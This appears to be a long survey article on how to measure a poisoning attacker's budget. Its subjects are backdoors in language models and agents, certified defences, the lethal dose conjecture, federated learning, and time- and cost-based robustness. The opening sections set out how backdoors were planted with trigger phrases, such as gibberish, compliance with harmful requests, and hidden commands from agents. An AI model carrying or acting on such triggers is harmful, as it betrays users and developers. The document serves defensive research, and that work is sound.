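Poisoning papers usually state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training set. For language models, this made attacks look harder as the models grew. Developers train larger models on more tokens (words or pieces of words), so a fixed percentage requires more poisoned text. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which few outsiders could place.

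Souly and colleagues tested whether a poisoning attack needs to control a certain percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. To plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They trained every combination of model size and document count with three random seeds. Extra runs on half or double the usual amount of text brought the total to 72 models.

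With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. A guarantee for a budget of 0.001 percent would therefore cover this attack on the largest model but not on the smallest, although the attacker writes the same 250 documents for both.

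The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

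These backdoors were simple: producing gibberish, switching from English to German, or complying with a request the model would otherwise refuse. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened, and how fast it did so depended on how they had spread the poisoned samples through the data. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The experiment also does not show that 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

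*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea of a fixed count but finds a higher one. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool calls (requests by an AI agent to use another program) in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90 percent of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even with the smallest clean dataset, where 750 would be 49 percent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' work, so the experiment is a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison. The results do show that the required number depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

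Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more difficult backdoor. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. When 0.1 percent of the training data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 percent. The backdoors remained after a full course of further training on clean data and were stronger in larger models.

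But 0.1 percent meant roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, the backdoor with the rare trigger worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts. With about 50,000 documents it worked on 0.8 percent. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference is probably noise. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective trigger at low doses and kept the amount of training text constant. Their results leave open whether a fixed count is enough for this kind of backdoor, but they show that 250 is not a universal threshold.

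A smaller dose of poison may also reach the training set but have little effect. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. At 0.1 percent poison, their 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training, the difference fell to 2.6 points, and larger models kept less of the effect. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments planted different behaviours and used different further training. But nobody can yet predict from model size alone whether poison will last.

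It is also risky to combine the two best-known numbers, the one-in-750 survival rate and the 250 documents, as Graf and colleagues do. The comments in their study averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long runs of gibberish. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish poison but keeps about two thirds of planted claims. An attacker who can get 250 short comments into a training set may therefore not be able to plant the gibberish backdoor.

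For image classifiers, the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs also varies with the target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make CIFAR-10 models misclassify particular photographs of aeroplanes. They imperceptibly changed 500 training images (1 percent) and left the labels alone. They targeted 100 photographs and tried to have each classified as each of the nine wrong classes, with eight trials for each pair of photograph and class. The average success rate was 79 percent. The attack always worked for 59 percent of the pairs, and worked less than 40 percent of the time for 17 percent of them.

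Xu and colleagues also calculate the minimum amount of poison needed without running an attack. They first find a set of model weights that would give the photograph the wrong label. For training to end at those weights, the poisoned examples have to cancel the pull of the clean ones, which would otherwise move the weights away. Each example can exert only a limited pull, so the poisoned share has to exceed a certain minimum. This minimum helps to rank photographs by difficulty, but it isn't a certificate, because it applies to one set of weights and another set that gives the same wrong label might need less poison. Xu and colleagues want attacks judged on the hardest photographs, but a defender setting a budget should look at the easiest ones, since an attacker with a free choice of target will choose from those.

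The amount of poisoned data needed for a simple backdoor is best stated as a count, but the best unit for what an attacker can control depends on the route. The number of images on lapsed domains grows with the dataset's list of URLs, so a percentage describes that route fairly well. A count better describes the comments someone can post or the labels a dishonest contractor can falsify, because those numbers don't grow when developers add clean data. It seems safest to report the count and the size of the dataset, so readers can work out the percentage.

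### What current certificates tolerate

Published certificates against poisoning cover small datasets and small numbers of changes. Levine and Feizi's partition-voting results are still a reasonable guide to the scale. They certify half of the test images against 509 insertions or removals on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) compares its certificates for CIFAR-10 with a vote among 100 models, which cannot tolerate more than 50 changes. The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues handles training sets of 80 to 320 examples. Given an hour on a set of 100, it could prove the worst case for at most five altered labels.

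*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* reports some of the highest recent figures. On the easy task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, more than 45 percent of test predictions are correct and certified when 2 percent of the roughly 13,000 training images, or about 260, carry backdoor poison. For attacks that also alter labels, some certificates on the same task extend to 3.5 percent, or about 455 images. The method trains thousands of models and assumes that the attacker changes each poisoned image by an L2 distance of at most 1.0. The figures therefore do not apply to an attacker who owns the domain that hosts an image and can replace the whole picture.

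The access assumption also matters for certificates against altered labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improves partition voting for this case. The usual proof assumes that one altered label is enough to change a model's vote. The paper instead calculates how many altered labels each model can withstand, then finds the fewest that would change enough votes to overturn the prediction. Suppose that ten models vote unanimously and that ties go to the current winner. The usual proof tolerates five altered labels. If changing any one model's vote takes 40 altered labels, an attacker has to alter 240 labels to change six votes, so the prediction survives 239.

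On CIFAR-10, this approach with ten parts certified up to 26.5 percent more altered labels, in the median, than the usual proof with 1,000 parts. The exact calculation is for an idealised, infinitely wide neural network, and it assumes the attacker can change only labels, not images. The buyer of a lapsed domain controls the images but cannot change the captions in the published list, so a certified budget for labels, however large, gives no protection against him.

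These figures are smaller than the 40,000 images that 60 dollars would buy by a factor of about 80 or more. They compare much better as percentages of the dataset, since 509 of 60,000 MNIST digits is 0.85 percent, well above the attacker's 0.01 percent. The percentage would be the right comparison if the same method worked equally well on a larger dataset.

Partition voting would not produce a useful model that tolerates 40,000 changes, because it would need at least twice as many models, or 80,000. That number assumes the developers assign images to parts by web address, which the buyer cannot change, so that each replaced image affects only one model. Dividing 408 million images among 80,000 models leaves 5,100 for each. Tolerating the 1,000-dollar attacker would take 408,000 models with 1,000 images each. Levine and Feizi could divide MNIST into 3,000 parts because 20 digits are enough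 to train a passable digit reader. Nobody would expect 5,100 examples to train a useful model of images and captions, let alone 80,000 such models that all agree.

### The lethal dose conjecture

This trade-off may be a limit on every defence, not only on partition voting. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that the tolerable number of poisoned examples depends on how much clean data the task needs. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learning method gets a particular prediction right with reasonable probability. According to the conjecture, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than about

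N/n

poisoned ones. The "about" hides a constant factor. The attacker in the formal statement knows the distribution of the clean data, may insert and remove examples, and succeeds when the chance of a correct answer is no better than guessing.

Intuitively, a learner needs about n examples to learn the task. If one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner cannot rely on the sample being clean. With 50,000 training examples and a task that needs 500, the lethal dose would be around 100.

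Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in several simple settings. In one, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn the label of each of k groups. This takes on the order of k examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the training data defeats any defence. At the other extreme, the learner can only memorise m unrelated inputs. This takes about m examples, and poisoning about 1/m of the data defeats any defence. They also prove the same relationship for classes whose examples follow bell-shaped distributions around unknown centres.

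Partition voting comes close to this limit if the conjecture is true. Each of its models needs about n examples, so N examples can train N/n models, and the vote can tolerate up to half that many poisoned examples. The most promising way to get a larger certificate is then to learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by also training the voting models on slightly altered copies of their images. This doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a German traffic sign dataset, without reducing accuracy. The CIFAR-10 certificate is still far below thousands of examples.

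The conjecture also gives a quick test for a budget. If an attacker controls 0.01 percent of the data, a defence can protect only the predictions that the best learner could make from about 10,000 clean examples. At 0.05 percent, the figure falls to about 2,000. These figures don't depend on the size of the dataset, so a percentage is the natural unit for what an ideal defence could tolerate.

The conjecture is consistent with the experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which adding clean text did not help, because it concerns the best possible defence and ordinary training is far from that. The clean text presumably never contained the trigger, so more of it taught the models nothing about how to respond to it. Partition voting would at least separate the poisoned documents. If developers split the text into ten parts, 250 poisoned documents would leave about 25 in each, and 100 were too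 few to backdoor a whole model. Voting might therefore stop the attack, but this is a guess based on one kind of backdoor, and the certificate for ten models would cover at most five inserted documents.

One reason to doubt the conjecture as a general law concerns the attacker's goal. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture exaggerates the danger from attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, because it treats each prediction separately, and the poison that spoils one prediction may do nothing to another. The argument is right, but it offers little reassurance against an attacker with a single target.

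The N/n rule can also mislead when labels are noisy. Suppose a million people answer the same yes-or-no question and 51 percent are correct. A learner that takes the majority answer needs a sample of about 1,100 to have a 75 percent chance of being right, so N/n is around 900. But the correct answer leads by about 20,000 votes in the full data, and an attacker would have to insert about that many to reverse the result. The rule therefore underestimates how many inserted answers the learner can tolerate by a factor of more than 20, and the error grows as the answers get closer to an even split. N/n is safer as a rough guide for tasks with clean labels than as a limit on what any certificate could achieve.

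### Which number has to be larger?

The table gives sample figures for how many training examples an attacker can insert, how many a known attack needs, and how many a certificate tolerates. The certificate figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 hold for half of the test images, and the figure in the last row holds for 45 percent of them.

| Quantity | Setting | Examples | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
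| Attacker can insert | LAION-400M, 60 dollars | 40,000 | 0.01% |
| Attacker can insert | LAION-400M, 1,000 dollars | 204,000 | 0.05% |
| Attack needs | One chosen image misread, LAION-400M | 1,000 | 0.00025% |
| Attack needs | Gibberish backdoor, 13-billion-parameter model | 250 | 0.00016% |
| Attack needs | Tool-call backdoor in fine-tuning | about 1,000 | 24–56% |
| Attack needs | One chosen photograph misread, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% |
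| Certificate tolerates | MNIST | 509 | 0.85% |
| Certificate tolerates | CIFAR-10 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Certificate tolerates | Ones and sevens, small changes only | about 260 | 2% |

The figure for misclassifying one image in LAION-400M comes from a simulation in which Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on the result. The model mislabeled a chosen image in 60 percent of cases. In a second test, replacing 1,000 images made a safety filter flag a harmless picture more than 90 percent of the time. The attack needs images with suitable captions, so it costs more than the $1.50 suggested by the average price. Carlini and colleagues used images from domains priced at $1,000 in total.

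A certificate is useful as a security claim only if it tolerates at least as many examples as the attacker can insert. Tolerating more than the known attacks used is not enough. A certificate for 300 documents would rule out the 250-document backdoor, but an attacker who can place thousands would use more. The doses in the table are also only what particular attacks on particular models have needed so far, and a better attack could need less. On CIFAR-10, the certificate tolerates nine changes for half of the images, while the attack used 500. Between those two numbers, there is neither a proof of safety nor, in these experiments, a demonstrated attack.

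For a model trained on the open web, the available certificates fail this test by a wide margin. They can pass it where a developer controls who supplies the data. Suppose the bank with the cheque reader trains it on 60,000 digits labelled by 300 contractors, 200 digits each. One dishonest contractor can falsify 200 labels, which the partition-voting proof counts as at most 400 insertions and removals. If the bank's digits are about as easy as MNIST, half of its predictions are certified against 509 such changes. Two contractors together could make 800, which exceeds that budget. The bank can therefore assume that no two contractors conspire, which is more specific than a general assumption about poisoned data, and look for evidence about whether they do.

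## How many participants in shared training can an attacker control?

The bank's assumption that no two contractors conspire is a budget counted in people. Such budgets are standard in federated learning, where many participants, called clients, train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a central server picks some clients and sends them the current model. They train it further on their own data and send back an update, a proposed change to each of the model's weights. The server averages the updates and applies the result. Google uses this method for next-word prediction in Gboard, its phone keyboard.

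The server never sees the data, so a malicious client can send any update. The adversary budget is usually the share of clients that are malicious.

### Why the server needs a number

Plain averaging tolerates no malicious clients, because one client with a large enough update can move the average anywhere. Researchers have therefore proposed robust aggregation rules, and several of the best known need the adversary budget as an input.

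For each weight, trimmed mean sorts the proposed values, drops the m highest and the m lowest, and averages the rest, where m is the number of malicious clients expected in that round. With 50 clients and m = 4, it averages 42 values. If four attackers all send enormous values, the rule drops all four. If their values stay within the range of the honest ones, they can shift the average only slightly, but small shifts can add up over many rounds.

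Multi-Krum accepts or rejects whole updates. It repeatedly picks the update that lies closest to its neighbours, then averages the picked updates. The number of picks c must satisfy n − c > 2m + 2, where n is the number of clients in the round. With 50 clients and m = 4, it can use at most 39 updates.

If m is too low, the server accepts some attackers' updates, and if it is too high, the server discards honest ones, often from people whose data is unusual. Taking the median of the proposed values avoids choosing m, but it lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the median reached 84.2 percent accuracy, while plain averaging reached 86.6 percent.

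### A quarter of a billion phones

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Back to the Drawing Board*, which examined whether the budgets in this literature were realistic. The leading attack papers assumed that up to 25 percent of clients were malicious, and defence papers assumed up to 50 percent. Most of these papers simulated 50 to 100 clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25 percent would be 250 million phones.

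Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two ways to attack the model through a phone. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and writes the update himself. In data poisoning, he only feeds bad data to the normal training program, which is easier but limits what the update can contain. They put the practical maximum at 0.01 percent of clients for model poisoning and 0.1 percent for data poisoning. For Gboard, that is 100,000 and one million phones, respectively.

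They defend these low figures mostly on cost. A cheap phone costs around 25 dollars, so 100,000 phones would cost 2.5 million dollars and 250 million phones would cost 6.25 billion. The attacker could instead rent hacked phones or slip malicious code into a popular app, but would then have to evade Android's security checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. People with such access could make more money from stolen logins or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of participants, but could probably take over the server as well.

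These are the judgements of well-placed people, drawn from surveys and a Google workshop, not counts of hacked phones. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The paper also assumes that the provider already keeps out fake accounts.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that they report in their introduction for plain averaging. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters sorted by writer, and Purchase contains shopping records.

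| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper concludes that federated learning with plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The data-poisoning column supports this, but the model-poisoning column does not, because it shows losses of 10 and 9 points on two of the three datasets. Elsewhere the paper calls a drop of 3 to 7 points significant for a commercial service. The figures are also rough. The results section puts the FEMNIST losses at about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning. The CIFAR-10 simulation had 1,000 clients by default, and 0.01 percent of 1,000 is a tenth of a client.

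A more serious problem is that the paper measures accuracy by the highest value the model reaches in any round, so an attack that ruins the model in round 300 doesn't lower the best earlier score. The paper notes that, with plain averaging, a single malicious client that writes its own update can stop all further learning once the server picks it. In the FEMNIST simulation, with 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, the server has about a 90 percent chance of picking that client at least once. The reported accuracy is therefore what a provider would get by testing every version of the model and keeping the best one.

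Real systems also pick more clients per round, up to 5,000 according to the same paper. If 0.01 percent of clients are malicious, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is 0.5 percent with 50 clients and 39 percent with 5,000. An attacker would probably corrupt one of the first two or three rounds of 5,000 if the provider used plain averaging.

The paper's case for defences that need little computation is much stronger. Even with 1 percent of clients malicious, attacks in most settings lower accuracy by less than one point when the provider uses trimmed mean, Multi-Krum or a simple cap on the size of each client's update. The low budget is therefore reassuring for a provider who uses some defence, but it does not justify going without one.

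### Fake clients are cheap

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, reconsider the assumption that providers keep out fake accounts. They distinguish compromised clients, which are real devices that an attacker has taken over, from fake clients, which the attacker creates, for example by simulating many phones on one computer. Gboard and Siri have protection against fake clients, but smaller applications built on other companies' software may not.

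One estimate assumes that an attacker can buy control of a hacked device for $1 and that one device in a hundred has the target application and real user data. A fake client therefore costs $1 and a compromised one $100. Both prices are illustrative assumptions.

Compromised clients are useful to an attacker because their data shows what honest updates look like. Mozaffari and colleagues propose a mixed attack that needs only a few compromised clients. The attacker trains an image generator on their data and uses its output to craft convincing updates for many more fake clients. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 original clients. The table shows the results when 10 percent of all clients are malicious.

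| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy lost, trimmed mean | Accuracy lost, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 39.78 points | 1.32 points |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 54.24 points | 35.20 points |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 55.77 points | 47.79 points |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 55.83 points | 49.29 points |

The mixed attack with five compromised clients does nearly as much damage as 100 compromised clients for a twentieth of the price. The 500 dollars buy 500 hacked devices, of which five have real data and another 106 serve as fakes. Adding a single compromised client turns a nearly useless attack on Multi-Krum into a serious one. The defenses did badly even though Mozaffari and colleagues had told the server exactly how many malicious clients were in each round, which no real server would know. The losses were smaller on FEMNIST. When the attacker controlled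 10 percent of clients, all of them compromised, trimmed mean lost 8.81 points and Multi-Krum lost 5.72.

The share of clients an attacker controls is a poor measure of the attacker's effort unless the size of the population is known. In this experiment, an attacker can control 10 percent of the clients for 112 dollars. At the same price per fake client, controlling 10 percent of a service with a billion honest users would cost about 111 million dollars, even if the provider did nothing to stop it.

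### Which budget fits which system

The limits of Shejwalkar and colleagues are defensible for an app with around a billion users and working checks against fake accounts, because an attacker would need more than 100,000 hacked phones to exceed them.

A small service that anyone can join has to assume a far larger adversary budget. At 1 dollar per fake client, outnumbering 1,000 honest clients costs 1,001 dollars, so almost anybody can afford a majority. No rule that relies on an honest majority can then help. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) simulated fake hospitals, and three defences failed once the fakes made up 50 or 60 percent of participants. FoolsGold, a defence that penalizes clients whose updates look alike, withstood even 60 percent. But when each fake added its own random noise, FoolsGold penalized the honest hospitals instead.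 Such a service has to limit who can join before any assumed budget makes sense.

In a consortium of banks or hospitals, it is natural to count the attacker's budget in whole members. One dishonest member out of ten is already 10 percent, so the high percentages assumed in the literature are less implausible here. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in this setting because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. That is a reason to assume one or two dishonest members out of ten rather than four.

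Recent papers have barely changed these estimates. *FIDELIS* (2025) tests its defence with 50 to 150 clients, of which 5 to 45 percent are malicious. *XFED* (2026) tests attacks in which 1 to 30 percent of 10,000 clients are malicious. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) allows any malicious share below half, although its server does not need the exact number. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) describes a share below 20 percent as realistic and assumes at most 10 percent.

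Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue for assuming that an attacker controls 1 to 10 percent of clients, which is 100 to 1,000 times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. Like Shejwalkar's group, they reason from the cost of hacking devices rather than from a count of hacked devices. Their simulations have 100 clients, where 1 percent is a single client, so the two ranges may suit systems of different sizes.

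The better evidence in Chen and colleagues' paper concerns what an attacker can achieve with a given share of participants. When the server picked ten clients at random each round and the clients differed in data, computing power and connection quality, several backdoor attacks became weak or unstable on tables of shopping and hospital records. Others still worked well on images and text. The paper lists 14 software platforms for federated learning, 11 of which offer no protection against poisoning. A system that relies on plain averaging cannot withstand even the smallest of these attacker budgets.

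### From the population to a single round

Estimates of an attacker's reach describe the whole population, but an aggregation rule only sees the clients in one round. Suppose that 1 percent of clients are malicious, the server draws 50 at random each round, and the rule tolerates four. On average, a round contains half a malicious client, so a tolerance of four looks generous. The chance of drawing five or more is

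1 − Σ C(50, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(50−j), summed over j from 0 to 4, ≈ 0.000146,

or about one round in 6,900. Over 10,000 independent rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000146)^10,000 ≈ 0.77.

The assumption about the population is true throughout, and the assumption behind the rule still probably fails.

One such round can destroy the model. Suppose honest clients propose changes between −0.1 and 0.1 to some weight and five attackers propose 1,000. Trimmed mean with m = 4 drops four of the attackers' values and the four lowest honest ones. The fifth attacker's value stays in and raises the average of the remaining 42 values to about 24. The attackers can do the same to every other weight. A server that tests each new model would detect the damage and return to the previous version, so a careful attacker would choose a smaller change that passes the test. Attackers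 who coordinate can also count how many of them the server has picked for each round, and behave honestly until there are five in the same round.

Exceeding the tolerance does not guarantee that an attack succeeds, but it removes the proof that it fails. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how to choose the sample size and the tolerance so that this is unlikely to happen in any round. Let β be the malicious share of the population, α the share of a round that the rule tolerates, T the number of rounds, and p the desired probability that no round exceeds the tolerance. It is enough to draw at least

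ln(T / (1 − p)) / D(α, β)

clients per round, where D(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)) measures how far apart the two shares are. For 50 clients, 10,000 rounds and p = 0.99, the formula calls for a tolerance of eight. It errs on the side of caution, since the exact calculation shows that six is enough. Six out of 50 is 12 percent, twelve times the malicious share of the population.

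In one experiment by Allouah and colleagues, 15 of 150 clients (10 percent) were malicious and training took 500 rounds. Using the formula, they drew 26 clients per round and tolerated up to 11 malicious ones, or 42 percent. It may therefore be reasonable to tolerate nearly half of each round even when a much smaller share of the population is malicious. However, assuming too many attackers weakens the guarantee, because the error that their theorem allows in the trained model grows with the tolerated share.

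Larger rounds narrow the gap. With 5,000 clients per round and 1 percent of clients malicious, tolerating 90 malicious clients per round (1.8 percent) keeps the chance of any failure in 10,000 rounds below 1 percent. All these figures assume that the server draws clients uniformly. But phones take part only when they are available, and an attacker can keep his devices charged and connected all day, which would get them selected more often than uniform sampling would.

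*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) avoids the problem by having the server store each client's latest update and apply the robust rule to all of them, including those from clients not drawn that round. Malicious clients' share of the updates in every round then equals their share of the population. With 20 percent of clients malicious and 10 percent taking part per round, this method kept training stable where existing ones failed. Each stored update is as large as the model, so the method is practical for a few hundred clients, but hardly for a billion phones that each take part only occasionally.

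## In what units should an attacker's effort be measured?

A budget restrains an attacker only if it is measured in something the attacker is short of. Poisoned examples are often too easy to get. Levine and Feizi certify half of the MNIST images against 509 insertions. Buying lapsed domains in LAION-400M gives an attacker control of images for 0.15 cents each, and at that price 509 images would cost 76 cents. Doubling the size of the certificate would raise the cost to only about $1.50. Client counts have the same weakness when anyone can join the training and a fake client costs a dollar.

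Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that this situation is common. When developers scrape the web, an attacker can always post more, and when users supply the data, one person can pose as many users. They propose limiting how long the attacker is active but not the number of examples.

### Time

Wang and Feizi give every training example a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. They measure an attack by its earliness, the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its duration, the time from the first poisoned example to the last. Suppose a company collects headlines until the end of December and an attacker posts poisoned ones from the start of September to the end of October. The attack has an earliness of four months and a duration of two, regardless of how many headlines the attacker posts.

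This assumes that the attacker cannot set birth dates directly. Nothing he inserts or removes may carry a date from outside the period in which he was active. He can still choose when to post, and he can block somebody else's upload and resubmit it later, which gives it a later date.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, is a form of partition voting that divides the data by date. At the end of each period, say a month, the developers train a new model on data from the last n periods. The k most recent models vote on each input.

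The proof for earliness is short. Suppose the attack began at most τ months before collection ended. Any model trained before that has no poison in its data, so its vote stands. At most τ models remain, and the proof lets the attacker control all of them. The prediction is therefore safe if, among the older models,

votes for the winner > votes for any rival + τ.

Equality is enough if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner. The number of poisoned examples does not appear in the condition.

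In an example with 11 models, each trained on one month of headlines, eight file a new headline under "politics" and three under "travel". If the three oldest models vote for travel, the prediction survives an attack that began two months before the end, because the nine models trained before it vote six to three for politics, and 6 is more than 3 + 2. The prediction does not survive an attack that began three months before the end, because the eight earlier models vote five to three, and 5 is less than 3 + 3. If the three newest models vote for travel instead, the prediction withstands an earliness of five months, because the attacker gains nothing by taking over models that already voted against the winner.

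An attack of limited duration may fall anywhere in the record, so the proof has to cover every position. Both votes above survive any two-month attack, which affects two consecutive models, but not every three-month attack. If each model used three months of data, a single poisoned month would affect three models and could overturn either result. When each model uses n months of data, an attack lasting τ months affects τ + n − 1 models. With one month of data per model, the vote also withstands any two inserted or removed examples, whatever their dates.

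Developers can compute these certificates on data that may already contain poison. If an attack of a given length turned the clean data into the current data, an attack of the same length could turn the current data back. A certified prediction is therefore the one the clean data would have produced.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from February 2012 to December 2017, which the site had sorted into 41 categories. They predicted the categories of each month's headlines using only earlier months, and scored the last 35 of the 71 months. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54 percent of the time. Accuracy fell only slightly when 24 monthly models voted, and a sizable share of the predictions were certified against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. These limits are close to 12 months, the most that a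 vote among 24 monthly models can certify.

Each monthly model was a simple classifier on top of RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained on a large body of text. The certificates cover only the headlines, not RoBERTa's training data.

The other, more fundamental qualification is that eight months of honest news cannot change a prediction that is protected against eight months of unlimited poisoning. A system with this protection is slow to adapt when the world changes, so long certificates suit subjects that change slowly. For world news in the benchmark, a model trained on the latest month was right 59 percent of the time, and one trained on the latest 12 months only 26 percent. For travel, the longer period was better, at 62 percent against 52.

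### Who keeps the clock?

The safest birth date for an example is the time the defender first saw it, because the defender's own clock records it. An upload date on a website is only as reliable as whoever runs the site. HuffPost sets its own publication dates, so an outsider who gets a poisoned headline published there cannot backdate it, but someone who buys a lapsed domain runs the server and can display any date.

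The assumption also rules out removing or altering anything older than the attack. A company can meet this condition by storing its own copy of each month's data, but people who download LAION-400M cannot, because the buyer of a lapsed domain can replace an old image. Dating each image by its download does not help, because someone who fetches the whole set in a week gives every image nearly the same date, so the data cannot be split into periods for the vote.

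Time is also scarcer for some attackers than for others. Someone who wants to distort coverage of an event announced last month could not have started a year ago, however much money they have. But an attacker with a general aim can leave an automated account posting for 13 months with little extra effort. The delay still gives the defender longer to notice, and Wang and Feizi suggest that methods for detecting poison could use the additional data.

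### Money

Evading a detector can cost fraudsters and spammers money, and several researchers have built these costs into the attacker's budget. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) consider a fraud detector that sees the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone costs the fraudster something, but the usual norms cannot measure that change, and imperceptibility has little meaning for it. Kireev and colleagues therefore add up the costs of all altered features and limit the total. Under their approach, raising a feature's value may cost more than lowering it.

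Some features take much more effort to change than others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, note that spammers can register a new domain name more cheaply than they can rent a new server, and that removing a signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. Suppose a domain costs 10 dollars, a server costs 50, and a spammer has 100. He can add ten domains, or two servers, or five domains and one server. An L-infinity limit of two on each feature would forbid the ten domains, even though he can afford them, and would allow two domains with two servers, which cost 120 dollars.

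Chen and colleagues used such knowledge to train decision trees, which classify an input by comparing its features with thresholds. For each possible threshold, their method finds the training examples an attacker could move across it and assumes the attacker places them where they do the most damage. It then chooses the threshold that performs best under that assumption. On a dataset of spam links from Twitter, evading the resulting trees took 10.6 times as much effort as evading trees trained the ordinary way. They measured this effort with an exact solver, which finds the successful change to an input that requires the least effort. Its result is as good as a certificate because it proves that no change requiring less effort works.

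The unit is still not dollars. An expert sorts the cost of raising and lowering each feature into four classes, from negligible to high, and the researchers tune how much change each class allows. Allowing more change usually reduced accuracy and did not always make the model more robust. Without dollar amounts, a relative increase in cost is hard to interpret, because a tenfold increase matters a lot if evasion used to cost $1,000 but very little if it used to cost ten cents.

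A budget in money can also vary from one input to the next. Kireev and colleagues define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some margin. An attacker content to break even will spend up to $2,000 to get a $2,000 payment past the detector, but no more than $200 on a $200 payment. The defender can read the gain off the payment, but a saboteur's gain is much harder to express in dollars.

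In tests on data about Twitter bots, card payments and home loans, defences that assumed the same budget for every input could become weaker against attackers who care about profit. Defences built around the attacker's gain worked well against both these attackers and those with the same budget for every input.

Kireev and colleagues trained their models on attacked examples and tested them with further attacks, so these defences have no certificates. A certificate in dollars seems feasible, though. To speed up training, the researchers replaced the true costs with simpler ones that are never higher. A proof that covers every change within the budget at the simpler costs would also cover every change the attacker can afford at the true costs.

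The defender doesn't need to know the exact prices an attacker pays, only a lower bound. If a stolen account costs at least 5 dollars, a certificate computed at 5 dollars still holds when the going rate is 8. The defender has to revise the bound if prices fall below it.

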